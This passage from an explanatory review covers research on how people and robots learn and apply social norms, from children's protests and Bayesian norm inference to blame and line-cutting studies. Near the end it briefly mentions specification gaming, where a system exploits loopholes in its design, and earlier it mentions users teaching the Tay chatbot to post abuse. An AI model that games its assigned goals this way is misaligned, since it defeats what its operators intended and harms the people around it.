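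Malle and colleagues add that a network of norms could not simply copy the network of word meanings. "Table" and "chair" are closely linked in memory, for example, but people are supposed to eat at a table and sit on a chair. Malle and colleagues also suggest that norms may have no direct links at all, and that features that occur together in a scene may activate them jointly. In that case, being quiet and returning books on time would come to mind together only because both norms apply in libraries. A drawing based on what people type about a library would look the same whether or not the norms were directly linked.

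## How do people learn norms?

Norms differ between communities, so people have to learn most of them from those around them. In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that a learner has to work out the norms of each context and estimate how prevalent they are and how strongly people demand them. They suggested that learners can draw on four kinds of evidence: explicit instruction, patterns of behavior, the consequences of behavior, and other people's approval or disapproval.

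### The ice-cream queue

Their example is a beach on a warm day, where many people are eating ice cream and many are standing in line to buy it. Only standing in line follows a norm, but counting how many people do each would not reveal that. Counting how many people put milk in their coffee would not show whether that is a norm either.

Malle and colleagues think a norm is more likely when people behave uniformly, as they do when waiting in line but not when eating ice cream. Uniformity is only a small clue, though, because it can have other causes. For example, they point out that people walk upright because it suits human anatomy, not because of a norm.

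The consequences of a behavior are more informative. Everybody would rather order as soon as they reach the stand, so waiting is a sacrifice, and they presumably have a reason to make it. Many norms also benefit other people, such as tipping and holding doors open. Taking a stranger's ice cream is rare and visibly upsets the stranger, which suggests that it breaks a prohibition. But sacrifices and benefits can't distinguish a norm from generosity. A man who buys an ice cream for somebody else's crying child spends his own money to make the child happy, but nobody demands that he do it.

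Disapproval shows the demand directly. When somebody cuts in line and the others scold him, he and everyone within earshot learn that there is a norm. A learner can also judge how strong the norm is by how harshly people scold. Malle and colleagues cite Brauer and Chaurand, who found in 2010 that the more deviant people think a behavior is, the more likely they are to express disapproval of it.

Approval is much less useful. People don't praise someone for standing in line, because compliance has become normal. They mostly praise behavior that exceeds the norm, and hardly ever praise someone for avoiding forbidden behavior, such as cheating on a test. A newcomer who relied on praise might therefore conclude that buying ice cream for strangers is the norm and queuing is not.

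Prohibitions are the hardest norms to learn by watching, because a newcomer who never sees a behavior has no obvious way to tell whether it is forbidden or just uncommon. At an ice-cream stand where everyone follows the norms, for example, nobody takes a stranger's cone and nobody recites poetry, but only taking the cone is forbidden. Disapproval would show the newcomer that a behavior is forbidden, but only after someone had broken the norm, which happens less often where people follow norms closely.

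Instruction could fill the gap, since a sign or a sentence can state a prohibition outright. A speaker can also convey prevalence ("Everybody here is making a donation") and, through word choice, demand. But few laws appear on signs, and Malle and colleagues think spoken instructions may be even rarer, citing Cole Wright and Bartsch's study of two children, *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations* (2008).

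The two children tended to take an active part in moral conversation. They talked mostly about what other people did or were like, mainly to give or ask for reasons, communicate feelings, and approve or disapprove. Announcing rules isn't among these main purposes, which fits the claim. But the children differed substantially even from each other, so the study is weak evidence for a general statement about how often people put norms into words. The kinds of evidence also overlap in such talk, as when a parent who says "Don't, that's hers" disapproves, gives a reason and states a prohibition all at once.

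### Max plays it wrong

Malle and colleagues also claim that from the age of two or three, children readily infer norms from other people's behavior. They cite Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), *The Sources of Normativity*, who used a puppet called Max to test whether young children think a game has a right and a wrong way to play it.

In the first study, 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds each met an adult with some unfamiliar objects. One task used a board with a gutter at one end, a building block, and two pieces of wood that fitted together into a bat. Either pushing the block with the bat or tilting the board would get the block into the gutter. In the experimental condition, the adult called pushing "daxing" and treated tilting as an accidental mistake. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as equally good and named neither. Then the child had a turn.

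Max, whom a second experimenter controlled, now arrived and tilted the board. He did the same thing in both conditions, but in the experimental condition it was a mistake, because he had announced that he was going to dax. In the control condition he had said only that he was going to show the child something. The researchers counted normative protests, which were about how the game should go ("It does not go like this!"), and imperative protests, which were commands ("Take the stick!") and might express only the child's own preference.

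Three-year-olds made more normative protests when Max was making a mistake than when he was not (t(23) = 3.32, p < .01). Two-year-olds showed no reliable difference (t(23) = 1.14, p = .26). When the researchers also counted commands, protest was more common when Max was making a mistake, and this effect did not differ reliably between the ages. The case for two-year-olds therefore rests on commands, which are more ambiguous than normative protests. Rakoczy and colleagues reasonably reply that a mere preference for pushing should have produced as many commands when Max was not making a mistake.

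A further study with 24 three-year-olds tested whether children apply a rule only where it belongs. All of them learned the same game, in which a half-red, half-blue block served as a die and a player could post a block through a hole only when the die showed blue. Max then ignored the game and built with the blocks. The children protested much more if he had said that he wanted to dax as well than if he had said that he would rather build (t(23) = 4.73 for normative protest alone). In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) tied the rule to a place instead, so that the ordinary use of an object was a mistake at one location and fine at another. In their review, Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) infer from such studies that children are quick to draw "agent-neutral" conclusions, meaning that they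 take a rule to bind every player.

These clever experiments don't quite support the claim for which Malle and colleagues cite them. The children did not have to infer a norm from what people did, because an adult taught it to them. The adult named the correct action, marked the other one as a mistake, and in the later study explained the rules. The studies show that three-year-olds need very little teaching before they start to enforce a rule on somebody else, but they reveal less about how children discover rules that nobody explains.

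A 2016 study by Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello provides better evidence for this. In it, three-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing a single action. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) cites the study as a sign of how quickly people learn norms. But a learner who infers a norm from one action will also infer norms that don't exist, such as that people must put milk in coffee, and will depend on others to correct the mistake.

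Protest is also an imperfect measure. Children who had intervened more often in simple warm-up tasks also protested more in the main ones (r = 0.46, or 0.32 after controlling for age), so some children who did not protest may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to mention it. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much the method can reveal about early normative understanding. All the children in the 2008 studies were native German speakers from urban daycare centers, and children elsewhere may not correct a stranger's puppet so freely.

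*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* makes a more basic objection, that the rules of a game are not social norms. A game's rules define it, so somebody who tilts the board isn't daxing at all, whereas somebody who shouts in a library is still in the library. The same work argues that norms in children's natural play are negotiable and vary with the situation, and that normativity begins in the first year as a practical skill. The objection seems right about how the rules originate. It is weaker against the protests, because a child who insists that Max play properly is making a demand of him, and demand is one of the two things the 2019 definition requires.

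### From visitors to an interval

Sarathy and colleagues designed their 2017 algorithm with a first-time visitor to a library in mind. The learner starts with one context, one type of norm and a list of candidate actions, such as six things that a library might permit. A source is anything that provides evidence, such as a student, a librarian or a sign. Each source has an endorsement for each action, which is 1 if the source indicates that the action is permitted, 0 if it indicates that the action is not permitted, and "unknown" otherwise. Sources are also weighted, so a librarian can count for more than a small boy running past the stacks.

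Six yes-or-no answers can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and the algorithm treats each combination as a hypothesis about the library. This lets it keep track of norms that go together, such as bans on talking and on yelling. It then goes through the sources one at a time and updates the interval [α, β] for every action:

α_new = p₁ · α_old + p₂ · a

β_new = p₁ · β_old + p₂ · b

Here [a, b] is the interval that the new source alone would justify, and p₁ and p₂, which add up to 1, are the weights of the old interval and the new source. The paper's formulas for a and b give [1, 1] for a plain "yes", [0, 0] for a plain "no", and [0, 1] for "unknown".

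Suppose that p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.2, and that the learner wants to know whether the library permits whispering:

| Evidence | Interval for "whispering is permitted" |
|---|---|
| None yet | [0, 1] |
| A student endorses it | [0.20, 1] |
| Another student endorses it | [0.36, 1] |
| A librarian does not | [0.29, 0.80] |

The order of the sources affects the result because later sources overwrite part of what came before. If the librarian had come first, the same three people would have produced [0.36, 0.87]. The weights matter even more. If the learner had set p₂ to 0.5 for the librarian, the last row would be [0.18, 0.50], and whispering would look rather doubtful.

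Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on the yes-or-no answers of 30 participants in their recognition study. Four of the six actions were the same for the library and the jogging path, so the algorithm had to learn that running is fine in one place and not in the other, and it did. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy and colleagues made the task harder. Two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom while the evidence came in. One always knew where it was, and the other was unsure around the doorway. Some of the results were:

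| Permission | Participants who said yes | Agent sure of its location | Agent unsure at the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | [0.63, 1.00] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | No data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

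The agent that knew its location produced intervals that include the participants' actual answers, and where it had no evidence it stayed at [0, 1]. The agent that was confused about its location counted what it saw at the doorway as evidence about both rooms. This gave it more data for each room and therefore narrower intervals, about 0.22 wide instead of 0.37. But its intervals for talking and walking in the library miss the participants' answers by a wide margin, so the confusion made it more confident and less accurate.

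The table also contradicts Sarathy and colleagues' claim that the algorithm's remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement among people. Participants agreed completely about reading in the library and split almost evenly about talking there, but the better agent's intervals for both are 0.37 wide. The widths are equal because the update rule multiplies the width by p₁ after every plain answer, yes or no. The width therefore depends on the number of answers and not on whether they agree, and disagreement only moves the interval toward the middle.

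A bigger limitation is that nobody in these tests observed any behavior. The papers describe learning from observation, but the data were people's answers about whether an action was permitted. Participants had already done the difficult part, which was judging what is permitted. When the algorithm has to start from behavior, Sarathy and colleagues propose treating a student who is reading as endorsing reading. By the same reasoning, the man eating in an armchair under the "no food" sign endorses eating, and it is unclear what people endorse by not yelling. The algorithm is a neat way to pool testimony about permissions, but it doesn't solve the problem of the ice-cream stand.

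### What a reward leaves out

Engineers often have machines learn behavior from rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and learns which actions bring the highest total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches others and works backward to the rewards that would explain their choices. Either method could in principle teach a robot to stand in line.

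Malle and colleagues mainly object that such a robot would learn only that standing in line is the best action there, not that a norm makes it so. This is also why they separate learning from representation. Suppose a child in the robot's care felt faint and needed water from the stand. The norm of waiting one's turn would then conflict with the norm of helping. The robot might do the right thing and go to the front if its rewards happened to be set that way. But it would have compared two numbers without representing either norm, so it could not recognize the conflict or explain to the people in line why it had pushed past them.

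Each way of learning from rewards also has difficulties. An inverse learner that observed a classroom might infer that the teacher was breaking the students' rules, because it doesn't represent that a norm can apply to some people and not others. A robot that learned by trial and error would have to offend people to learn which actions are offensive. It could practice in a virtual world, but Malle and colleagues suspect that building such a world may be as hard as building in the norms. A system that learned from sanctions would seldom receive praise for doing what a prescription requires, and would learn a prohibition only when somebody broke it. It would therefore do worst in an orderly community, where people seldom break prohibitions, even though that is where one would want to raise a robot.

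Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, that rewards measure only what an action brings about. In the standard mathematical setup, a reward is attached to a change from one state of the world to another. Delivering a message politely and delivering it bluntly both end with the message delivered, so both earn the same reward. A designer could add the listener's feelings to the description of the world, but then the robot would have to know about feelings. A robot with a politeness norm could be polite even without knowing what would follow.

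The argument applies to an agent that stores only the values of actions. Rewards could still help an agent learn norms if it held explicit rules and used rewards to learn how much each one matters. Malle and colleagues credit Kasenberg and Scheutz with algorithms that learn explicit norms from observed behavior and try to resolve conflicts between those norms. But in 2019 they wrote that no existing algorithm could use the consequences of behavior, including the benefits that people forgo when they comply with a norm.

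### Working back from behavior to a rule

Bayesian models address that gap. They treat a norm as a possible cause of what people do, alongside people's own desires, and ask how probable the norm is given the behavior:

P(norm | behavior) = P(behavior | norm) · P(norm) / P(behavior)

Suppose a newcomer to the beach thinks a norm of queuing is as likely to exist as not. Nine customers in ten would wait their turn if there were a norm, but only one in ten would otherwise. After seeing a single customer wait, the newcomer should put the probability of the norm at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. People who have just bought ice cream, however, will eat it with or without a norm, so watching them leaves the probability of a norm of eating it at 0.5.

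The same reasoning suggests that Malle and colleagues were a little too pessimistic about prohibitions. Suppose that one customer in 20 would take an unattended cone if nothing forbade it, and one in 1,000 if something did. Seeing one customer leave the cone alone raises the probability of a ban only from 0.5 to 0.51, but seeing 50 in a row do so raises it to about 0.93, if they decide independently. The absence of poetry recitals is much weaker evidence of a ban, because hardly anybody would recite poetry at an ice-cream stand anyway. What people don't do can therefore be good evidence of a prohibition if the learner knows what they are tempted to do.

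Tan and Ong tested 200 participants in the United States to see whether people reason roughly like this. In one story, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table. Casey sees this and either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In another, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches. Some participants estimated the inputs to the calculation, such as how likely Bailey was to return the tray if there was a norm of doing so, or if Bailey wanted to. About 50 others per story saw what the characters did and judged how likely it was that the norm existed. Tan and Ong used the first group's estimates to predict the second group's judgments.

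Participants thought the norm was less likely to exist after Bailey left the tray, and more likely once Casey objected. They combined evidence from two people with different roles, which a learner who only counted compliance couldn't do. They also thought a norm would make Bailey more likely to return the tray regardless of what Bailey wanted, so they did not treat norms as just another desire.

The models' predictions correlated with the average judgments as follows:

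| Model | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires affect actions separately | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favor the model in the top row, mainly because of the littering story. For the trays, that model did no better than one without norms. They suggest that people may differ in how they think norms work, which could make the averages harder to interpret. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* also acknowledges that many participants were certain of the norm before anybody in the story had acted. The experiment therefore tested how people revise their beliefs about familiar norms more than how they learn new ones, and Tan and Ong recommend a less familiar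 setting for future work.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, used simulated agents in a setting where a newcomer did not know the norms. The agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some land belongs to particular agents, as shown only by colored markings, and an agent's appearance shows its role. One possible norm prohibits stepping onto a square that has apples on it and lies in another agent's territory. Another requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent polluted.

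A newcomer assumes that the others share some set of norms while pursuing their own interests. When an agent passes up apples it would be expected to want, the newcomer becomes more confident that a norm protects the apples. Malle and colleagues had found no algorithm that used a forgone benefit as evidence of a norm in this way. Oldenburg and Tan report that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than "model-free" agents, which learn from sanctions by adjusting their habits and have no model of the world. The norms also persisted as experienced agents "died" and novices replaced them.

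These agents learn explicit rules, each with a condition and a required or forbidden result, so a program could in principle quote a rule or check it against another. This answers the main objection to reward learning, but each agent still maximizes a reward, minus the expected penalty for breaking the norms it believes in.

The method has its own weak points. A newcomer can consider only rules that the researchers' formal language can express, and that language already contains ideas such as foreign territory and pollution. The newcomer also needs a fairly accurate idea of what the others want. If all of them disliked the apples from one tree and the newcomer didn't know it, their shared taste would look like a ban. Oldenburg and Tan also define believing in a norm as believing that everyone complies with a rule at least a certain share of the time. This definition includes prevalence but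 not demand, so it leaves out Casey's objection, which was such good evidence in the restaurant.

### Teaching a robot nurse

Since every kind of evidence has gaps, Malle and colleagues recommended a "hybrid" approach in 2019. Researchers would find out which norms a robot needs for its role and build them in. The robot would then learn from the people around it, adding new norms and revising old ones. The 2020 paper applies this approach to a robot nurse's assistant. Its starting set of norms would come from surveys like those with the photographs, training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. Most combinations of context and action are irrelevant, so the set has no norms for them.

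The robot would improve this set by playing a "Norm Learning Game" with people from the hospital. In the simplest version, a teacher types that the robot is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse has asked it to take medication to Ms. Jones. The robot proposes a sequence of actions, and the teacher corrects it. Malle and colleagues distinguish three mistakes that a teacher might find:

- The robot may have misjudged the context, for instance by confusing a patient's room when the patient is alone with the same room when a doctor is there. The teacher names the right context and perhaps the features that identify it.
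- It may lack a norm, such as having to ask the chief physician's permission before picking up pain medication. The teacher adds it.
- It may have the right norms but the wrong strengths, and so walk through an open door without announcing itself. The teacher explains which action matters more, perhaps with one of the graded words that Malle had tested.

The game handles prohibitions fairly well. People list fewer prohibitions than prescriptions when they look at a scene, so Malle and colleagues expect that they will also teach fewer. In the game, teachers don't have to think of prohibitions themselves, because the robot can propose something forbidden and the teacher can object. The ward is imaginary or virtual, so no patient is harmed. The adult in the daxing experiment did much the same thing by tilting the board and treating it as a mistake. In both cases the learner sees a violation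 that well-behaved people would seldom commit.

The paper's claims about human teachers are predictions, however. Malle and colleagues had not yet fully tested the model, and they inferred what teachers would do from what people typed about photographs. That inference could easily be misleading, because someone who can't think of a single hospital prohibition in a minute might still object at once to a robot that is about to wake a sleeping patient.

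Teachers can also be bad at teaching, or malicious. The 2019 paper mentions "the cases of Tay and Chappie". Tay was a Microsoft chatbot whose users taught it to post abuse, and Chappie is a robot in a film. Malle and colleagues reply that children face bad teachers too, and that a community has to make up for the failings of some of its members. The game could help with this, because a robot that has heard from many teachers can point out where they contradict each other. Somebody would still need to tell the robot what a contradiction means. If one nurse wants patients woken for their medication and another does not, one of them may be wrong about the ward's norm, or the ward may have no norm on this.

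## How do norms enter into people's judgments and actions?

A robot nurse could have an excellent set of norms and still be unable to use them. People use norms to judge others' actions and to choose their own. Malle's group has a detailed theory of how people judge, supported by experiments, but its account of how norms guide action is mostly a proposal for machines.

### Blame starts with an event

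When a phone rings loudly in a library, people can judge that the event breaks a norm before they know whose phone it is. To blame an agent, they also need to know who is responsible and why it happened, since the phone may belong to a careless student, a doctor on call, or somebody who left it behind an hour ago.

In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe describe the questions that take people from the event to the agent:

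1. Did somebody cause it? If a faulty fire alarm made the noise, there may be nobody to blame.
2. Did that person do it intentionally?
3. If so, for what reasons? A man who left his phone on because his wife was about to give birth will get less blame than one who enjoys annoying people.
4. If not, should the person have prevented it, and could they have? A visitor who walked past a sign about phones could have silenced his. A visitor whose phone had a broken mute switch perhaps could not.

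People also rely on norms to answer these questions. A reason often justifies an act because another norm supports it, such as the norm of being there for one's wife. Whether someone should have prevented an accident depends on norms about who must look out for what, and these are usually stricter for a librarian than for a visitor. A robot that knew only the ban on noise would therefore misjudge blame even if it knew exactly what the man was thinking.

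In *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame* (2017), Guglielmo and Malle tested the order of the questions. They told participants about a bad event and recorded what the participants wanted to know next. In three studies, participants were most likely to seek information in the order the theory predicts, and were fastest when they did so, even under time pressure.

An older experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, reported in *Culpable Causation* (1992), makes the process look less orderly. Participants read about a man who had an accident while speeding home to hide something from his parents. Some read that it was an anniversary present for them, and others that it was cocaine. The second group was more likely to name him as the main cause of the accident, although the driving was the same. This suggests that people consider motives before they have settled the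 cause.

The two findings are compatible, because people can ask questions in a sensible order and still let a later answer bias an earlier one. An engineer would want to build the order into a robot and leave out the bias. But a robot that has to predict whom people will blame would also need some model of the bias.

### The first quarter of a second

People seem to notice some violations almost at once. In *Right or Wrong?*, Jos van Berkum and colleagues (2009) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people with contrasting ethical and political backgrounds, including strict Christians, as they completed an attitude survey on subjects such as drugs, medical ethics and social conduct. One statement called euthanasia either acceptable or unacceptable. The same word could offend one group and suit the other, so differences between the words themselves could not easily explain the results.

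Readers' brain responses changed within 200 to 250 milliseconds of the first word that clashed with their values. Strong disagreement also quickly affected how they processed the sentence's meaning. By comparison, people in the recognition study with the photographs took more than a second to confirm even an obvious norm, but they also had to choose an answer and press a key.

The experiment shows that people evaluate what they read very quickly, but it is weaker evidence that a norm comes to mind. The participants read opinions they disagreed with and did not see anyone break a rule. A participant may object to euthanasia out of personal conviction, which is not a norm by the 2019 definition. The early response could also reflect surprise or dislike. To show that norms are involved, researchers would have to separate norms from personal convictions, for example by testing people on a local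 rule that they know well but privately think is silly.

### Can people judge without feeling?

Malle and Scheutz's claim that moral judgment needs little affect fits the theory of blame, since none of the theory's questions is about how the person judging feels. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, by contrast, thinks moral judgment usually begins with a quick intuition, often an emotional one, and that people mostly find their reasons afterwards.

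In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (2005), Thalia Wheatley and Haidt tested how emotion influences moral judgment. They used hypnosis to make people feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. Participants then judged moral violations more harshly when the description contained that word, even though the disgust had nothing to do with the act.

Such effects are much weaker across the wider literature. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 studies in which researchers had induced disgust unrelated to the act being judged. The average effect was small (d = 0.11, or about a tenth of a standard deviation), and it vanished (d = −0.01) when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This removes one argument for the importance of emotion, but it bears less on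 anger at the act itself, the emotion people usually have in mind.

Studies of brain damage provide better evidence against Malle and Scheutz. In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for social emotions. These patients were unusually willing to approve of harming one person in a direct and upsetting way to save several others. Their answers to other moral dilemmas were normal.

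So emotion probably affects some verdicts. But the patients still reached verdicts, mostly the usual ones, which supports the claim that people can make moral judgments even when much of the feeling is missing. Neither side has tested whether somebody could *acquire* normal moral judgment without emotion. The six patients in this study had already spent a lifetime learning norms, and they may have learned some of them because breaking them once felt terrible. A robot's designers can supply norms in other ways, so this question matters less to them than to a psychologist.

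### What norms do to a plan

In the 2019 proposal, prescriptions set goals, permissions confirm them and prohibitions block them. For example, a prescription to collect empty trays gives a goal to a robot that clears cafeteria tables. If the robot is already planning to cross the dining area, a permission to do so confirms the plan. A prohibition on taking plates from people who are still eating keeps it from clearing the next table, where people are still eating. Prohibitions also cover the consequences of actions, so the robot has to give up a route that would make its cart bump a customer's chair, even if no norm mentions the route.

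Malle and colleagues suggest limiting the contexts in which a robot works and letting it plan mainly from the prescriptions of its current context, which should be few. They warn that comparing every step it considers with everything it knows to be forbidden would quickly lead to a "computational explosion". The robot can go ahead with a goal that is among the prescriptions, but it may need to ask somebody about any other goal.

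This would keep a robot out of trouble but make it rather tiresome. Many useful actions in a cafeteria, such as handing a customer a napkin, are neither required nor forbidden, and the robot might query each such request. A bigger problem is that Malle and colleagues call prescriptions "safe to pursue" if the right ones are active, but that is only true of the goals. A robot could collect trays very efficiently by hurrying people through their lunch, so it would still have to check its means against the prohibitions, which was the demanding part.

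The closest thing to evidence that people plan like this is their slow responses to prohibitions in the recognition study. But nobody in that study was planning anything, so the separate roles of the three types in planning remain a design for robots with some indirect support from psychology.

### A conflict with made-up numbers

When every available action breaks a norm, the agent should choose the one with the lowest total penalty. The robot that takes a child who feels faint to the ice-cream stand for water faces such a choice.

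All the numbers that follow are invented. Let the demand value D be 0.85 for waiting one's turn and 0.95 for helping a faint child, on the scale where 0.5 is neutral. Their strengths, 2 × |D − 0.5|, are then 0.7 and 0.9. A simple cost that rises with both strength and time is

total cost = sum of (strength of each broken norm × minutes it stays broken)

Waiting in line would take ten minutes, and pushing ahead would take one. Asking the people in front for permission would take a minute and a half, and they would agree.

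| Option | Minutes breaking the norm of waiting | Minutes leaving the child without help | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in line | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Push ahead | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Ask to go first | 0 | 1.5 | 1.35 |

The robot should ask, which seems right, and if there were no time to ask, it should push ahead. Now suppose the child is well and just wants a drink, so the strength of the helping norm falls to 0.2. Waiting then carries a penalty of 2.0 and pushing ahead a penalty of 0.9, so the robot would still choose pushing ahead over waiting. In a four-minute line, the penalty for waiting would be only 0.8, and the robot would stay where it was. This robot is therefore more willing to jump a longer line, even though it would be pushing past more people.

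Kasenberg and Scheutz's method is more refined than this. It expresses norms as statements about what should hold over time and searches for a course of action when outcomes are uncertain. But somebody still has to supply the strength of each norm. The example suggests that a single number per norm is not enough, because how bad it is to jump a line depends on who is waiting and why the person jumping it is in a hurry.

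Norms also vary in more than strength. *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance*, a theoretical paper on how brains might produce compliance, distinguishes a norm's importance from people's confidence that it applies and from how stable that confidence is when new information arrives. It suggests that people at a football match in Italy are more confident of a norm allowing abusive chants than of one against littering. A robot that was only half sure the crowd at the ice-cream stand was a line could reasonably halve the penalty it assigned to walking past, but it might do better to check whether people were lining up.

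### When people let someone cut in line

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, summarize an experiment on how people handle this case. Participants from Mechanical Turk imagined standing in line at a deli, for a single bathroom or at airport security, with each participant assigned one setting. Someone then wanted to cut in line, and the reason varied across 12 scenarios at the deli, seven at the bathroom and six at the airport.

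The researchers varied how long the person would delay the line, how much that person would gain, how much the people waiting would gain, and how likely such a situation was to arise. Likelihood makes sense as a factor because many people share the rule. Accepting a reason for cutting in that rarely arises does little damage to queuing, whereas accepting "I'm in a hurry" would let half the line cut in.

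Awad and colleagues conclude that people consider outcomes and what those involved could agree to when they decide whether to override the rule. They built a three-layer model of this process, in which facts about the situation feed into evaluations, such as how much somebody would benefit, and both can affect the final preference. The better of the model's two versions predicted with 78.7 percent accuracy whether a participant would let the person cut in.

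Their model reached 78.7 percent accuracy, the same as XGBoost, a widely used machine learning method. The other standard methods reached between 71 and 77 percent, so the claim that the model outperforms standard methods overstates the result. The new model trained about five times faster than XGBoost, and people can more easily follow how it gets from a situation to a verdict. But equal accuracy does not show that participants' minds have the three layers. Someone who has already decided to let a person through may then rate that person's need as greater.

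The line-cutting study suggests a different way for the robot with the thirsty child to reason. The 2019 proposal sets one norm against another, but in the line-cutting scenarios a good reason doesn't have to be a norm. Someone who will hold up the line for only a few seconds may be allowed to cut without having any competing duty. People appear to consider what the rule is for and whether breaking it this once would do any harm. Rob, the care robot, needed to reason about the painkiller rule in the same way. One could write every acceptable exception into the norm as a permission, but the study's 25 scenarios about just three lines suggest that the list would be very long.

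### Compliance as a change in value

Under the 2019 definition, people comply with a norm only if they follow it *because* the community follows and demands it. Other theories explain the same behavior by how the norm changes the value of each option.

Bicchieri's account, as *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance* summarizes it, uses game theory. An example, again with invented payoffs, is two roommates with a dirty kitchen. If both clean, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each roommate does better by not cleaning, whatever the other does, so nobody cleans. A norm that takes 2 points from anyone who shirks while the other cleans would reduce the shirker's payoff from 4 to 2. Cleaning is worth 3, so each roommate would then prefer to clean as long as the other does. If the other shirks, cleaning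 alone is still worth less than doing nothing (0 against 1), so the kitchen can also stay dirty.

Bicchieri's theory explains why a person with selfish aims would follow a norm, which the 2019 proposal leaves out. It also explains why compliance can collapse when people stop expecting it of each other. But the theory is a reconstruction of how compliance could be rational, not a description of calculations people actually make.

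*Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance* instead hypothesizes a mechanism made up of two brain systems. One works like a Bayesian learner, using what a person sees and hears to infer the kind of social situation they are in. The other learns by reinforcement what to do in that situation. A diner in North America notices the waiter, the bill and the good service, infers that a tip is called for, and tips because tipping has worked out well before. Similar service in Japan would not generally lead to a tip. Both systems learn from prediction errors, the differences between what a person expected and what happened. On this view, people comply partly because norms make others easier to predict.

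The paper presents this as a hypothesis about the brain, not a proven solution. It accepts the consequence that people can learn irrational or even immoral norms in the same way as good ones, because the learning systems are not specialized for morality.

A diner who has tipped for 30 years probably does so without thinking about what the community demands. By the 2019 standard, he may not be complying with a norm at all, which seems too strict. Yet he can tell a foreign visitor that people here are supposed to tip, so he has evidently stored more than a learned value for tipping. Most likely, people store both the rule and a feeling for what following it is worth, and rely on the rule mainly when the situation is new or somebody asks.

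The accounts also converge when norms conflict, because an agent that adds up how serious each violation would be is comparing the values of options, much as Bicchieri's roommates do. They still differ on prohibitions that face no competing norm. In the 2019 scheme such a prohibition stops a goal, while on a value account a large enough gain can always outweigh the prohibition. The value account is realistic for people, but one would usually prefer a robot that follows the 2019 scheme.

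### A robot with nothing to gain

Selfishness is only one source of conflict between goals and norms, which complicates Malle's suggestion that a robot without selfish desires might not need empathy or self-control to follow norms. A robot that has to deliver a sandwich quickly wants nothing for itself, but it has the same reason to cut in line as a hungry person. Any goal, even a generous one, can conflict with a norm if somebody gives it enough priority, as the example of the thirsty child showed. Awad and colleagues mention a related problem called "specification gaming", in which a system exploits loopholes in its design. This doesn't require selfish desires either. A robot may not need willpower, but it needs something that reliably holds back its assigned goal when a norm outweighs it, which is roughly what self-control does.

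Empathy is easier to split into two parts, estimating what other people need and sharing their distress. People who decide whether to let someone cut in have to estimate how badly that person needs to and how much the delay will bother everyone else. A robot has to make the same estimates, but it could do so without sharing anyone's distress. Malle has good reason to say that the robot need not feel sorry for the faint child, though it would still have to notice that she is pale and work out that ten minutes is a long time for her.

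### One miner or four

A robot that reasons and acts exactly as a person would may still not meet people's expectations, if people expect something different of robots. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported what they called the first comparison of people's moral judgments about human and robot agents. In their story, a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners. Either a repairman or a repair robot, depending on the version, can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Some participants read that the agent switched the train, and others that it did nothing.

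*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* summarizes two online experiments in which a total of 316 participants judged permissibility, wrongness and blame. Participants thought the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human, and far fewer called it wrong when the robot did it. They blamed the human considerably more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for switching. Malle and colleagues concluded in their subtitle that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots.

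That was a big conclusion for a small sample. With two agents and two decisions, each combination had only about 79 people, even after pooling both experiments. But the blame result reappeared more strongly in three further studies in Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), where people blamed robots more for inaction than for action. The difference between humans and robots appeared when a picture showed the robot as mechanical, but not when it looked like a person.

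Other results were harder to reconcile with these findings. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* also describes a study by Takanori Komatsu in which neither the type of agent nor the choice affected how wrong participants found the decision. In a later comparison of Japan and the United States, which Komatsu published with Malle and Scheutz in 2021, Japanese participants did judge a robot more harshly than a human for failing to act.

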